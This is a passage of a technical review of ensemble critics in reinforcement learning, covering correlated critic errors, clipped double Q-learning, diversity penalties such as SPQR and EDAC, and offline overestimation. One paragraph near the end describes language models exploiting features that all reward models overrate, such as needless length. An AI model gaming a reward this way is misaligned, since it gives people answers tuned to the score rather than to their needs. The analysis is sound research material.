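
For each state-action pair, SPQR arranges the critics' values in a symmetric matrix. With 50 critics, the matrix is 9 by 9 and has room for 45 different values. SPQR subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and computes the eigenvalues. The penalty measures how far the distribution of these eigenvalues is from the semicircle, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A weight β scales the penalty relative to the critics' ordinary training loss.

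Subtracting the mean removes any error that all the critics share. If every critic overrates an action by 50, the penalty is the same as if none did. The penalty acts only on patterns in the errors that differ between critics, so it cannot detect the shared error that remains after taking the minimum. Independent matrix entries give a semicircular distribution of eigenvalues only in the limit of very large matrices, and a semicircle does not prove that the entries are independent.

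The formula for the matrix's size also means that SPQR cannot work with twin critics. Two values fill only a 1-by-1 matrix, and its single entry becomes zero when SPQR subtracts the mean. The smallest ensembles in the paper have three critics.

On the data that Lee and colleagues tested, a larger penalty weight reduced the spikes and raised the acceptance rate at every step:

| Penalty weight β | Spikes | Tests accepting independence | Score on hopper-random |
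|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,434 | 30.4% | 31.3 |
| 0.01 | 2,360 | 59.0% | 33.6 |
| 0.1 | 2,182 | 80.4% | 35.6 |
| 1 | 1,844 | 91.4% | 32.6 |
| 10 | 1,603 | 92.3% | 32.7 |
| 100 | 698 | 97.6% | 32.9 |

At β = 100, the acceptance rate is what we would expect from independent values, but the score is lower than at β = 0.1. The score without a penalty appears to be An and colleagues' figure for 500 critics, whereas the other rows use 50. EDAC, which penalizes critics for responding similarly to changes in the action, reduced the acceptance rate to zero and scored only 10.3 here. Across 18 datasets, however, it averaged 85.2, slightly more than the 84.5 without a penalty.

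SPQR averaged 89.6 on those 18 datasets, often with fewer critics than the unpenalized agent. On one Hopper dataset it matched that agent's score with 50 critics instead of 500. In the maze and kitchen-robot tasks, SPQR raised another offline method's scores, but Lee and colleagues also increased the number of critics from two to three or six, so those gains can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

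A separate comparison on two HalfCheetah datasets kept the number of critics at ten. With the penalty, scores rose from 28.0 to between 30.6 and 32.4 on one dataset, and from 67.5 to between 69.2 and 71.7 on the other. Scores showed no steady trend as β increased from 0.01 to 10. If greater independence caused the improvement, we would expect scores to rise with β, at least up to some point. Lee and colleagues note that more independence does not guarantee the best score, because each task has its own best level of pessimism.

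The SPQR paper also compares the critics' values with real returns in online training. In an agent whose target is the average of 20 critics, SPQR reduced both the average bias and its standard deviation, and the paper presents the smaller bias as a sign of greater independence. Averaging 20 critics cancels most of the errors specific to each one, so the average could instead have become more accurate because the error they share shrank. That would be valuable, but it differs from making the remaining errors less correlated, and the paper doesn't report error correlations for this experiment.

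### Similar layers in a simple game

Networks can become alike for reasons other than a shared target. Sheikh and Bölöni studied this in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, using Maxmin agents whose networks train on separate batches. They compared the networks' layers with *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). Given the same n inputs, CKA builds an n-by-n table for each network of how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of inputs. It then measures how closely the two networks' tables match, from 0 to 1. For a layer with a single output, the version they used equals the squared correlation between the two networks' outputs.

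In their first example, which has no rewards or actions, they trained two networks to reproduce a sine wave. The networks differed in width, starting weights, batch size and learning rate. The similarity of their outputs rose from 0 percent before training to 98 percent after it. High similarity is a sign of successful training here, because both networks had learned the same curve.

Sheikh and Bölöni trained a Maxmin agent with two networks on the game Catcher for 5 million steps. After 500 and 2,000 episodes, the similarity between the networks was low and the returns were relatively high. After 1,000 and 3,000 episodes, the similarity was highest and the returns were lowest. Sheikh and Bölöni take this as evidence that similar networks perform worse. But these are four points from one training run, and poor play could instead be what makes the networks similar, since an agent that plays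 badly may see fewer kinds of situations and so give both networks less varied data to learn from.

Five penalties were tested for keeping the networks different. All are based on the *norm* of each network, a single number for the overall size of its weights. Four come from measures of economic inequality, such as the Gini coefficient. For two networks with norms ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ and average norm ℓ̄, this coefficient is |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|/(4ℓ̄), and training rewards a larger value. The fifth penalty rewards each network for having a norm far from the average.

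Two networks could satisfy the penalty by having unequal norms and still produce the same values, and so make identical errors. In these networks, doubling the weights and bias that feed into a hidden unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves every output the same. The penalties reduced the similarity of the output layers from over 96 percent to about 90 percent, which Sheikh and Bölöni argue leaves enough variation to keep the ensemble from turning into a single DQN. However, these percentages measure the similarity of the networks' values and do not give the correlation of their errors.

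The penalties improved scores considerably. On Catcher, the best penalized Maxmin agent reached the highest possible performance and stayed there after 2 million steps, while the unpenalized agent peaked at 3.5 million steps and then declined. The best penalties at least doubled the return on Pixelcopter and raised it by at least half on Asterix, although learning was slower at first. Each result is an average over five seeds. Sheikh and Bölöni selected the best of four penalty weights for each penalized result, but made no similar selection for the unpenalized agents.

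All five penalties helped, including in agents whose target is the average of the networks instead of the minimum, so the benefit does not depend on taking the minimum. The penalties could help by making the networks more diverse, since averaging also works better when errors differ, or through a direct effect on the weights.

Another experiment makes the role of diversity less clear. Sheikh and Bölöni started all the networks with identical weights, which they expected to be the worst case for an ensemble. The unpenalized agents did about as well as before on Catcher and Pixelcopter. Training on separate batches may have quickly made the networks different, or the initial differences may have mattered little. Separate batches could not make TD3's critics different, because those critics share their batches.

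### Decorrelated Double Q-learning

Chen applied a penalty to actual twin critics. Decorrelated Double Q-learning trains both toward a shared target but adds a penalty on the similarity of their last hidden layers. If f₁ and f₂ are the lists of activations in those layers, the penalty is the square of

cosine(f₁, f₂) = f₁·f₂/(|f₁||f₂|),

multiplied by a weight of 2. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

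The paper describes this quantity as the correlation between the critics, but it does not determine how similar their values or errors are. Suppose critic 1 has activations (1, 0) and output weights (14, 0), and critic 2 has activations (0, 1) and output weights (0, 14). The cosine is zero, yet both critics give the action a value of 14. If the true value is 10, both overestimate it by 4, and so does their minimum. The cosine can also change when one critic's hidden units are reordered, even though their order has no effect on what the network computes.

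Chen also changed the value estimate. The agent replaces Q₁ with

Q₁ − β(Q₂ − Q̄₂),

where Q̄₂ is the value from the second target critic and β is the cosine from the penalty. This is a *control variate*, a standard technique for reducing noise by subtracting a related quantity with a known average. Here the delayed copy stands in for the unknown average. The agent uses the lower of this corrected value and Q₂ in its target, and trains the actor on the corrected value. Chen did not test the penalty and the correction separately, so the results cannot show which of them mattered.

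The paper compares the highest average returns during a million steps of training, with one standard deviation:

| Task | Decorrelated Double Q-learning | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,265 ± 633 | 4,373 ± 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,958 ± 936 | 9,637 ± 859 |
| Hopper | 3,364 ± 584 | 3,224 ± 514 |
| Walker2d | 4,129 ± 271 | 4,583 ± 526 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 9,201 ± 186 | 8,911 ± 751 |

Chen used five seeds per task. The TD3 result for Ant appears to come from Fujimoto and colleagues, who reported 4,372 over ten trials with the same standard deviation, 1,000.33. If so, the two agents compared on Ant, where the difference in the table is largest, did not run under the same conditions. That difference is about 2.1 standard errors, and the difference on every other task is less than two. TD3 scored higher on Walker2d. These scores are modest evidence that the method as a whole helps on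 Ant, but they don't show how correlated the critics' errors were.

### Why critics can also move apart

In *GRAC*, Shao, You and colleagues (2020) found that twin critics could also differ too much, with the gap between them increasing dramatically and destabilizing training. Their agent has no target networks. To build a target, it considers two actions in the next state, one from an actor trained on Q₁ and another from a search for high values of Q₂. It takes the lower of the two critics' values for each action, then uses the higher of the two results.

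When they replaced this rule with clipped double Q-learning on Ant, Q₁ rose far above Q₂ at the next actions, and training diverged. With the full agent, the average difference between the two stayed near zero. They attribute the gap to the actor, which keeps choosing actions with high Q₁ values.

Selection produces such a gap. With ten equally good actions, critic 1's error at the action it rates highest exceeds critic 2's error there by 1.54σ(1 − ρ) on average, which is 0.15σ at ρ = 0.9. If the errors grow a hundredfold while ρ stays the same, so does the gap. The gap can therefore grow rapidly even when the errors are highly correlated.

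Correlation and CKA are also insensitive to differences in scale. Suppose the true values of three actions are 50, 100 and 150. Critic 1 estimates them at 100, 200 and 300, and critic 2 at 60, 120 and 180. The critics' values have a correlation of exactly 1, and so do their errors, but the gap between the critics ranges from 40 to 120. Taking the minimum removes 80 percent of critic 1's error. A high correlation makes the minimum ineffective when the errors are about equal in size, and training the actor on Q₁ alone is one reason their sizes might differ.

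The measurements also cover different actions. Lee and colleagues used actions from a fixed dataset, whereas Shao and colleagues used actions that the current actor chose in the next state. The shared target makes the critics agree mainly at recorded actions, so they can still disagree at new ones.

GRAC replaces target networks with an extra training term that could make the gap worse. The term keeps each critic close to its own current value at the next action, so if the two critics already disagree there, it helps preserve the disagreement. TD3 has target networks and no such term, so its critics may not separate as much.

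Shao and colleagues also tried training the actor on the minimum, as SAC does. This did slightly better than the full agent on Hopper and Walker2d but worse on HalfCheetah, Ant and the simulated humanoid, with four seeds per task. The size of the gap is therefore not enough to judge an agent by.

### Why higher scores do not identify the cause

A penalty can lower ρ by reducing the common error, which makes the critics more accurate, or by adding private error to each critic, which makes them less accurate. Suppose σ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, and a penalty adds an independent error with a variance of 1 to each critic. The correlation falls to 0.45, and taking the minimum deducts an average of 0.59 from the value of an action fixed in advance, up from 0.18, but the common error is as large as before.

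The extra deduction does not prevent the overestimation caused by selecting among actions. When the actor picks the highest minimum among ten equally good actions, it overestimates that action's value by 1.37 on average, compared with 1.33 before the penalty. Halving the correlation slightly increases the overestimate because the added errors give the actor more high values to choose from.

Even so, such a penalty can raise scores. It lowers the values of actions the critics disagree about, and in offline learning these are often unfamiliar actions that the agent should avoid. The measurements by Lee and colleagues fit this explanation. As β increased, the critics' values spread out more and their average prediction fell, much as it does when an agent takes the minimum over more critics.

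DARC, an agent with the opposite penalty, also beat TD3. Lyu and colleagues add λ(Q₁ − Q₂)² to the critics' loss, which pulls the two values together. They reason that independent critics make the value estimate more uncertain, and that the minimum is too low if one of them fails. DARC averaged 331 percent of DDPG's score, compared with 245 percent for TD3. It also has two actors and a target that blends a lower and a higher estimate. A version with two actors but neither the penalty nor the blended target reached 291 percent, so the penalty can account for only part of the gain.

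Pulling the critics together reduces the amount that taking the minimum subtracts from the value estimate, and pushing them apart increases it. Either can help, depending on whether the agent's values were too low or too high to begin with. The scores are therefore evidence that each regularizer helped its agent, but not that it reduced the correlation between the critics' errors.

A comparison of three agents could separate these explanations. The first would use ordinary twin critics, the second would add the penalty, and the third would omit the penalty but subtract a larger multiple of the gap, chosen so that its average value estimate matches the second's. Rollouts would then give the covariance of e₁ and e₂ in each agent, which equals ρσ², the variance of the common error. If the penalty reduces the common error, this covariance should be lower with the penalty, and the second agent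 should outperform the third, which is only more pessimistic.

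## Whether an actor can find actions that both critics overrate

An actor searches for high values by changing each motor setting slightly at every update. Taking the minimum hinders this search only where the two critics disagree, and they can agree in most of the directions the actor could move. In offline tests on Hopper, the lower of the two values ended up millions or even trillions too high, although a good policy's discounted return is only a few hundred. When the agent keeps collecting data, the same rule usually leaves values slightly too low, but heavy training between new observations can make them grow out of control again.

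### Directions in which the minimum deducts nothing

Take a recorded action at which the two critics agree, as training toward a shared target makes them do. A critic's *action gradient* g lists how steeply its value rises with each component of the action. For a step of small length k in direction w, critic i's value changes by about k(w·gᵢ), so the gap between the critics becomes

Q₁ − Q₂ ≈ k w·(g₁ − g₂).

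To first order, the gap stays at zero when the action moves in any direction perpendicular to g₁ − g₂, so taking the minimum doesn't lower the estimate. An action with d components has d − 1 independent directions like this, which is 2 of 3 in Hopper and 5 of 6 in HalfCheetah.

Suppose an action has two components, and both critics are correct at the current action, where their gradients are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). A step of 0.5 along the second axis raises one estimate by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, so the minimum falls. A step of 0.5 along the first axis raises both estimates, and therefore the minimum, by 0.5. If the true value falls by 0.5 over the same step, the minimum is too high by 1 even though the critics still agree.

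An actor that climbs the minimum will take this step. When two gradients have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the steepest direction up the minimum lies halfway between them, where the critics agree. The minimum rises there at √((1 + c)/2) times the rate of a single critic. This is the same factor that slowed the growth of overestimation under selection, with c in place of ρ. In the example, c is 0.92 and the factor is 0.98. Even when the gradients are at right angles, the factor is 0.71. Some step raises both values unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. Opposite slopes are common with one motor but would be a coincidence with several.

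If the data contain good and bad actions on all sides of the recorded one, both critics' gradients will be close to the true gradient, and the actor should follow them. Agreement between the critics is dangerous when both extrapolate a slope wrongly.

The wide-network formula that Ghasemipour and colleagues use suggests that this danger grows with the values themselves. In that formula, each critic's value and gradient are the sum of a common part, proportional to the targets, and a private part left over from the critic's starting weights. If the targets in the example grow tenfold, the common slope rises from 1 to 10 while the private slopes stay at ±0.2, and the cosine between the critics' gradients rises from 0.92 to 0.999. Once values start to grow out of control, the critics' disagreement becomes too small relative to the values to limit their growth.

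This holds only near the recorded action. Farther away, the critics' values may curve differently, so they can differ even in a direction where their slopes agree. If both slopes are 1 and the curvatures are 1/2 and −1/2, the minimum changes by k − k²/4 at a distance k from the recorded action, so it keeps rising until k = 2. Motor settings in these tasks usually run from −1 to 1, so an actor starting from the middle of the range would reach its limit before the minimum stopped rising.

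### How An and colleagues explain the need for many critics

An and colleagues turned to the gradients while trying to explain why their offline agent, SAC-N, needed so many critics. SAC-N replaces SAC's two critics with N and uses the lowest value in both the shared target and the actor's objective. They interpret this minimum as a lower confidence bound, which is the mean estimate minus a multiple of the uncertainty. Agents that explore online often add the multiple instead, to encourage the actor to try uncertain actions. An agent limited to a fixed dataset gains nothing from exploring and has good reason to avoid those actions.

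This worked well on many datasets, but on hopper-medium, recorded by a Hopper agent about a third as good as an expert, it took 500 critics. An and colleagues found that SAC-N performed worse when the critics' action gradients were more alike. Their explanation is a proposition about N critics that agree at a recorded action, have values that change linearly around it, and have gradients scaled to length 1. Let 1 − ε be the lowest cosine between any two of the gradients. The proof takes three steps:

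1. Every pair of gradients has a cosine of at least 1 − ε, so the average gradient has a squared length of at least 1 − ε(N − 1)/N.
2. The total variance of the gradients, summed over the d components of the action, equals 1 minus that squared length. It is therefore at most ε(N − 1)/N.
3. Some direction has no more than its equal share of this total, which is one part in d.

At a distance k in that direction, the variance of the critics' values is therefore at most

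k²ε(N − 1)/(Nd).

For ten critics in Hopper whose gradients have pairwise cosines of at least 0.9, the bound on the variance is 0.03k², which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.17k. The minimum of ten values is typically about 1.5 standard deviations below their mean, so taking it lowers the estimate by roughly 0.27k at most, whereas each critic's value rises by k in its steepest direction.

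The bound is looser than necessary for twin critics. Their two gradients differ along only one line, so if the action has two or more components, the variance in the least penalized direction is exactly zero, however different the gradients are. More generally, N critics leave at least one direction unpenalized unless N is greater than d, the number of action components.

However, counting directions does not explain how many critics each task needed. If ten gradients pointed in independent random directions, then by a standard result in geometric probability, the chance that some step would raise all ten values would be 9 percent in Hopper and 75 percent in HalfCheetah, which has twice as many action components. With 50 independent gradients, the chance in Hopper would be practically zero. Yet SAC-N used 10 critics on HalfCheetah and 200 to 500 on Hopper. The gradients in Hopper must therefore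 have been far from independent, which supports An and colleagues' emphasis on alignment.

They measured alignment by plotting the lowest cosine among all pairs of critics against the return as N increased, but this is limited evidence that alignment caused the poor returns. A larger ensemble has more pairs, so its lowest cosine tends to fall even if the critics are no more diverse. Returns also improve with N because the minimum deducts more from the value estimates. The lowest cosine and the return could therefore be correlated even if alignment had no effect on returns.

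### A penalty on aligned gradients

A direct test is to change the gradients while keeping the number of critics fixed. EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor Critic) does this by adding a penalty to SAC-N's critic loss. At each recorded action, the penalty is the sum of the cosines between the gradients of all pairs of critics, divided by N − 1 and multiplied by a weight η. It increases the total variance, which is equivalent to shrinking the average of the scaled gradients. The penalty would ideally increase the variance in whichever direction has the least, but calculating that direction during training takes a lot of computation.

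If that average reached zero, no step away from the recorded action could raise all the critics' values at once, so no direction would increase the minimum. This would hold even for two critics, whose gradients would then be exactly opposite. But a zero average would block steps toward better actions as well as worse ones. An and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty makes the policy favor recorded actions.

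Their test with 50 critics on the six Hopper datasets shows both effects. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert trained online:

| Hopper dataset | No penalty | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |
| Medium and expert mixed | 46.9 | 110.7 | 109.8 |
| Replay buffer of the medium agent | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
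| Replay buffer of the expert | 105.6 | 105.4 | 106.3 |

On the medium and expert datasets, the penalty raised performance from near-total failure to expert level with the same number of critics. On random data it hurt performance, as we would expect if it keeps the actor close to mostly bad actions. Training on the replay buffers worked without the penalty, probably because they contain the mistakes of many earlier policies.

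Pushing the critics' values apart directly did not work. On walker2d-expert, An and colleagues rewarded the critics for disagreeing about recorded actions. With a small weight on this reward, the values grew too large for the computer to represent. With larger weights, they fell far too low, averaging −929 at the largest weight, compared with 392 for EDAC. The standard deviation among the critics at the largest weight was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones. EDAC's were 1.2 and 10.5, so it barely penalized recorded actions but still penalized random ones heavily. EDAC's return was 5,236, and no version that rewarded disagreement exceeded 511.

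These results show that more disagreement between the critics around the recorded actions helps but, as with the other diversity penalties, they don't show that the critics' shared error shrank.

### Scores with two critics and with many

The main comparison covers 18 datasets from three simulated robots, with four random seeds for each. The number of critics appears in parentheses:

| Dataset | SAC (2) | SAC-N | EDAC |
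|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 0.8 | 100.3 (500) | 101.6 (50) |
| hopper-expert | 0.7 | 110.3 (500) | 110.1 (50) |
| hopper-full-replay | 41.1 | 102.9 (200) | 105.4 (50) |
| walker2d-medium | −0.3 | 87.9 (20) | 92.5 (10) |
| walker2d-full-replay | 27.9 | 94.6 (20) | 99.8 (10) |
| halfcheetah-medium | 55.2 | 67.5 (10) | 65.9 (10) |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 0.8 | 63.9 (10) | 61.3 (10) |
| halfcheetah-full-replay | 86.8 | 84.5 (10) | 84.6 (10) |
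| Average of all 18 | 16.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

Two critics scored below 2 on 10 of the 18 datasets. SAC-N and EDAC had almost the same average, so the main benefit of diverse gradients was a smaller ensemble. An and colleagues also tuned the number of critics and the penalty weight for these tasks, and they chose η = 0 for two of the random datasets. EDAC's average therefore includes two results from an ensemble without the penalty.

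An independent rerun in *CORL* (2022), a library of offline agents, found a larger difference between the two methods at the end of training. On hopper-medium, SAC-N's best score during training was 101.8, but it ended at 40.8, while EDAC ended at 101.7. Over nine datasets from the same three robots, the final scores averaged 83.5 for SAC-N and 92.9 for EDAC, but their best scores averaged nearly the same, at 95.6 and 96.4. Training with a large ensemble can thus produce a good policy and then make it worse. Neither method's final policy ever reached the goal in the antmaze tasks, where Ghasemipour and colleagues' shared-target agents had also failed.

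### Offline values compared with real returns

A policy can score poorly because both critics overrate its actions, because they are too pessimistic, or because they rank actions wrongly even though their estimates are about right overall. To tell these cases apart, we need to compare the minimum of the two critics' estimates with the policy's actual return.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contains this comparison for three Hopper datasets. For ensembles of 2, 4, 10 and 20 critics, it reports the policy's predicted value, taken as the minimum over the ensemble, less its actual discounted return:

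| Number of critics | Medium and expert mixed | Replay buffer of the medium agent | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.7 million | +15 million | +26 trillion |
| 4 | +2.9 million | +59,930 | +438 million |
| 10 | +320,000 | +8,920 | +1.1 trillion |
| 20 | +24,050 | +2,470 | +885,000 |

For scale, TD3's online return of about 3,300 in Hopper, spread over 1,000 steps, comes to about 330 after discounting. Since neither critic's value can be below the minimum, both critics' average values must have been too high by at least the amounts in the first row. So in offline learning, at least on these datasets, training led both critics to overrate the actor's choices by enormous amounts.

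The first-order argument describes how the error can start. Repeated fitting to inflated targets can then raise the values into the trillions, which a search within a bounded range of motor settings could not do by itself. Suppose the actor always finds an action that both critics rate 5 percent higher than the recorded one. Ignoring rewards, each round of fitting then multiplies the recorded value by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. Starting from 100, the value passes 26 trillion after about 680 rounds. An excess of just over 1 percent is enough to cause growth, because it more than offsets the discount factor of 0.99.

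Adding critics reduced the error by orders of magnitude overall, although ten critics did far worse than four on the medium dataset. Even with 20 critics, the values were much too high on all three datasets. An and colleagues report that five or fewer critics were enough for good scores on the replay datasets, but they used a corrected version of the data and trained for longer, so the results are not directly comparable. A policy can also score well while its values are too high if the error affects all actions about equally.

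If the actor's search causes the overestimation, restricting the search should reduce it, even without more pessimistic critics. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) introduced BEAR, an agent whose actor can choose only actions similar to those in the data. Its target blends the lowest and highest of its critics' values, which is more optimistic than the minimum alone. In the same comparison of predicted values with returns, BEAR's predictions were too high by 66, 1,399 and 4 on the three datasets, instead of by millions or trillions. Restricting the actor's search therefore reduced overestimation far more than taking the minimum of 20 critics did.

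Conservative Q-learning, the method the 2020 paper proposes, instead trains the critic to lower the values of actions the policy favors, relative to recorded actions, whether or not other critics agree on those values. Its predictions were below the real returns on all three datasets, by 43, 11 and 7. The similar step in PBRL, the agent from Bai and colleagues, lowers these values only in proportion to the critics' disagreement. If all the critics overrate an action equally, neither this step nor taking the minimum corrects the error.

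Adding more data of the same kind does not remove the problem. Kumar and colleagues trained SAC, which normally has two critics, on recordings of an expert policy controlling HalfCheetah. The trained agent's returns were negative while its value estimates became very large, and enlarging the dataset did not fix this. An expert's recordings contain few bad actions, so more of them provide little evidence about the actions that the actor wrongly prefers.

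### A dataset where two critics were enough

SAC with two critics scored 86.8 on halfcheetah-full-replay, slightly more than SAC-N or EDAC. The dataset is the complete replay buffer of an agent that learned online to expert level, so it contains the actions that earlier versions of that agent overrated, along with the rewards those actions actually earned. If a new actor moves toward an action that was overrated in this way, that action is likely to be in the data already.

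Kumar and colleagues' results support this explanation. In their tests, ordinary TD3 often did well on data from a random policy, which takes every action with equal probability, but failed on expert data. An and colleagues also found that two critics slightly outscored SAC-N on halfcheetah-random, 29.7 to 28.0.

But varied data was not always enough. Two critics scored only 41.1 on hopper-full-replay. On walker2d-full-replay they averaged 27.9 with a standard deviation of 47.3, which suggests that some runs succeeded and others failed. They also scored 0.8 on halfcheetah-medium-replay, where data collection stops while the agent is still mediocre. Differences between the robots may explain part of this. A Hopper that acts at random soon falls and ends the episode, so its data include every kind of action but few of the states that a good policy would visit, whereas HalfCheetah's episodes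 continue after a bad move.

### How new experience corrects both critics

An online agent tries the actions that its critics overrate and so collects the missing data about them from the environment. This data can correct an error even when both critics share it, because the correction does not depend on the critics disagreeing.

The final estimates of online agents therefore differ greatly from the offline ones. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) measured SAC's average error relative to the true value over the second half of 3 million training iterations, with five runs per task. With the minimum of two critics, the values were too low by 10 percent on the simulated humanoid, 4 percent on Ant, and 1 percent on both Walker2d and HalfCheetah. With a single critic, they were too high on all four tasks, by 944 percent on Walker2d and by 2 to 16 percent on the other three. New data alone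 therefore did not control the single critic's error on Walker2d, where taking the minimum made a large difference. Because these are averages, the small errors measured with the minimum could still hide actions that both critics overrated.

The correction takes time. With a million records in the buffer and 100 in each batch, a particular record appears in training about once every 10,000 updates. The actor usually repeats its mistake in similar states, which speeds up the correction. After 1,000 such steps, about one update in ten includes a relevant record. Early in training the buffer is small, so each new record has more influence, but the critics also have less other data to keep them accurate.

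TD3 and SAC usually perform one update per environment step. Some agents perform many more to learn from less experience, which also makes them reuse old corrections faster. But the actor is then updated many times before the environment returns a new reward, so it can move further into untried actions. Chen and colleagues ran SAC with 20 updates per step and found that its average bias fluctuated during training and varied widely between seeds. The errors were also very uneven across states and actions, which is worse for the actor than a uniform bias, and the agent did poorly on Ant and Humanoid.

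### Testing the critics on the actor's own choices

Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, tested whether critics are less accurate on actions that the actor prefers. They trained TD3 with clipped double Q-learning to make a simulated dog walk, and set aside 5 percent of its experience for validation. They reset the simulator to each held-out state, let the current actor choose a new action, and observed the outcome. The critics' loss was lowest on the training data, higher on the held-out data, and highest on the actor's new actions.

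Overestimation also increased when the number of updates per step rose from 1 to 8 and then to 16. New data kept the values from diverging completely, but severe overestimation early in training took a long time to fade. This happened despite the use of the minimum and architectural features meant to prevent divergence. Voelcker and colleagues note that the usual argument for the minimum assumes the critics' errors are independent, which may not be true in complex tasks.

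Their remedy gives the critics evidence about the actions that the actor currently selects. They train a model of the environment, use it to predict the outcome of the actor's choice in a recorded state, and replace 5 percent of each training batch with these predictions. The early overestimation disappeared, and heavier training no longer reduced performance on the dog tasks. When they generated the same amount of data with random actions, performance fell almost to the level reached without generated data. The improvement therefore came from information about the actor's own choices, not simply from a larger or more varied dataset.

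They also searched for the small changes to the actor's action that altered the critic's value the most. On the humanoid tasks, these changes had a larger effect on critics trained without the generated data, for at least part of training. When a critic's value varies this sharply, the actor can find more actions that the critic overrates. The test does not show how often both critics overrate the same action, because it compares a critic's value for one action with its value for a nearby action, not with a real return.

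Developers of language models face a related problem when they train a model against several reward models, which are networks that predict how people would rate an answer. Even if they use the lowest score, training can exploit any feature that all the reward models overrate, such as unnecessary length. Disagreement between the reward models cannot reveal this shared error, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out for panels of judges. New human ratings of the trained model's answers could correct this error, much as new rewards do for a robot.

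### When new data do not arrive fast enough

The most extensive recent evidence on heavy online training comes from *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They trained SAC with twin critics in very wide networks, 2,048 units per layer, without the normalization that such networks usually include. A monitor stopped any run in which the critic's loss passed 100 million or the average size of its values passed 1 million. With four updates per step, it stopped 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant within 80,000 steps. In nearly all of these runs, the loss reached its limit first, when the values were around 100,000.

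These runs received new experience at every step, but it did not reverse the growth in values. In the Walker2d runs that the monitor stopped, values grew by a median factor of 122 between step 15,000 and the stop, although each agent collected at least 18,000 more records in that time. Values were still growing at the end of 30 of the 33 Walker2d runs that were never stopped. The growth by step 15,000 was a fair predictor of which runs would fail soonest.

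The settings were deliberately harsh. Networks with 256 units per layer kept their values bounded on Walker2d over 40,000 steps, even with 16 updates per step. None of the 40 runs on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid with four updates per step triggered the monitor. On Walker2d, 17 of 32 runs were stopped. With the same seeds and layer normalization, which rescales the activity within each layer, none were stopped, but the median return was lower.

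Bu and colleagues logged the absolute size of critic 1's values but did not compare them with returns. Values near 100,000 cannot be accurate in these tasks. If the values were positive, the minimum in the shared target must also have been very high, because critic 1 learns from that target. Both critics would then have overrated the actor's next actions, as in the offline Hopper runs.

The actor's search is probably only part of the cause. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) proposes that divergence begins when critics overrate unfamiliar actions, and that the momentum of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, then keeps pushing the values up. In a test of this idea, adding a term that kept the actor close to actions in the replay buffer during an initial phase of heavy training made divergence much smaller but did not eliminate it. Unfamiliar actions therefore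 account for much of the growth in that experiment, and the paper gives preliminary evidence that the optimizer contributes to the rest. Keeping the actor close to old actions throughout online training would be a poor solution, because it would also prevent the exploration needed to correct the critics.

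## What the minimum costs, and what recent agents do instead

Taking the minimum can also make value estimates too low, especially where the errors the critics don't share are large. Some agents therefore lower their estimates by less than the full minimum would. Others average their critics and normalize the networks to control errors. Normalization can reduce the error the critics share, which taking the minimum does not remove.

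### How a small deduction builds up

Underestimates pass back through the targets just as overestimates do. If the critics start with correct values and the minimum deducts b on average in each round of training, the shortfall after n rounds is

γb + γ²b + … + γⁿb = γb(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ),

which approaches γb/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, it is 9.5b after 10 rounds, 63b after 100, and 99b in the limit.

For an action fixed in advance and errors with σ = 1, b is 0.564 if the errors are independent, and the values end up 56 too low. At ρ = 0.9, b is 0.178 and the values end up 18 too low. A high correlation therefore reduces the underestimation caused by taking the minimum, along with the benefit. An actor that favors overrated actions offsets some of the underestimation, but less so when one action is clearly the best, because the actor then picks it regardless of the errors.

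An underestimate of the same size everywhere would not change the ranking of actions. But when Hopper falls, the episode ends and no more is deducted from the value estimate, so staying upright looks less valuable than it is.

*Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that TD3's values at the end of training were below the real returns by 23 on Hopper, 82 on Walker2d, 187 on Ant and 238 on HalfCheetah. TD3's return on HalfCheetah was 10,105 over 1,000 steps, or roughly 1,000 after discounting, so its values there were about a quarter too low. A deduction of 2.4 per step would be enough to produce this gap.

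*Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* measured SAC's values on HalfCheetah as only 1 percent too low, possibly because SAC's actor maximizes the minimum itself, which offsets more of the deduction. The two papers also trained their agents for different lengths of time.

Saglam and colleagues argue that underestimation grows when rewards vary widely, because this increases the variance of the critics' errors. However, the critics share part of the added error, and taking the minimum does not lower the value estimate to account for that part.

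### Why underrated actions can stay underrated

Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation. They reason that the actor favors overrated actions but avoids actions with low values, so the policy does not spread those low values. This view is still common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a teaching text, presents the minimum as part of SAC and describes underestimation as usually less dangerous because it may only slow the policy's improvement.

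The argument works when the critics underestimate an action that the actor should avoid anyway. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, and the minimum estimates are 10 and 4, the target is still correct. But if the minimum estimates are 8 and 7, the actor picks the better action and the target uses 8 instead of 10. The shortfalls in TD3's values are evidence that underestimates do spread this way.

Underestimating an action can also keep an agent from collecting the data that would correct the estimate. Suppose SAC's actor favors an action worth 10, which both critics value correctly. An untried action is worth 12, and the critics' estimates for it are 13 and 9. The minimum is 9, so the actor keeps favoring the first action and collects no data on the better one. If both estimates had been 13, the actor would have moved toward the better action, and the rewards would have corrected both estimates.

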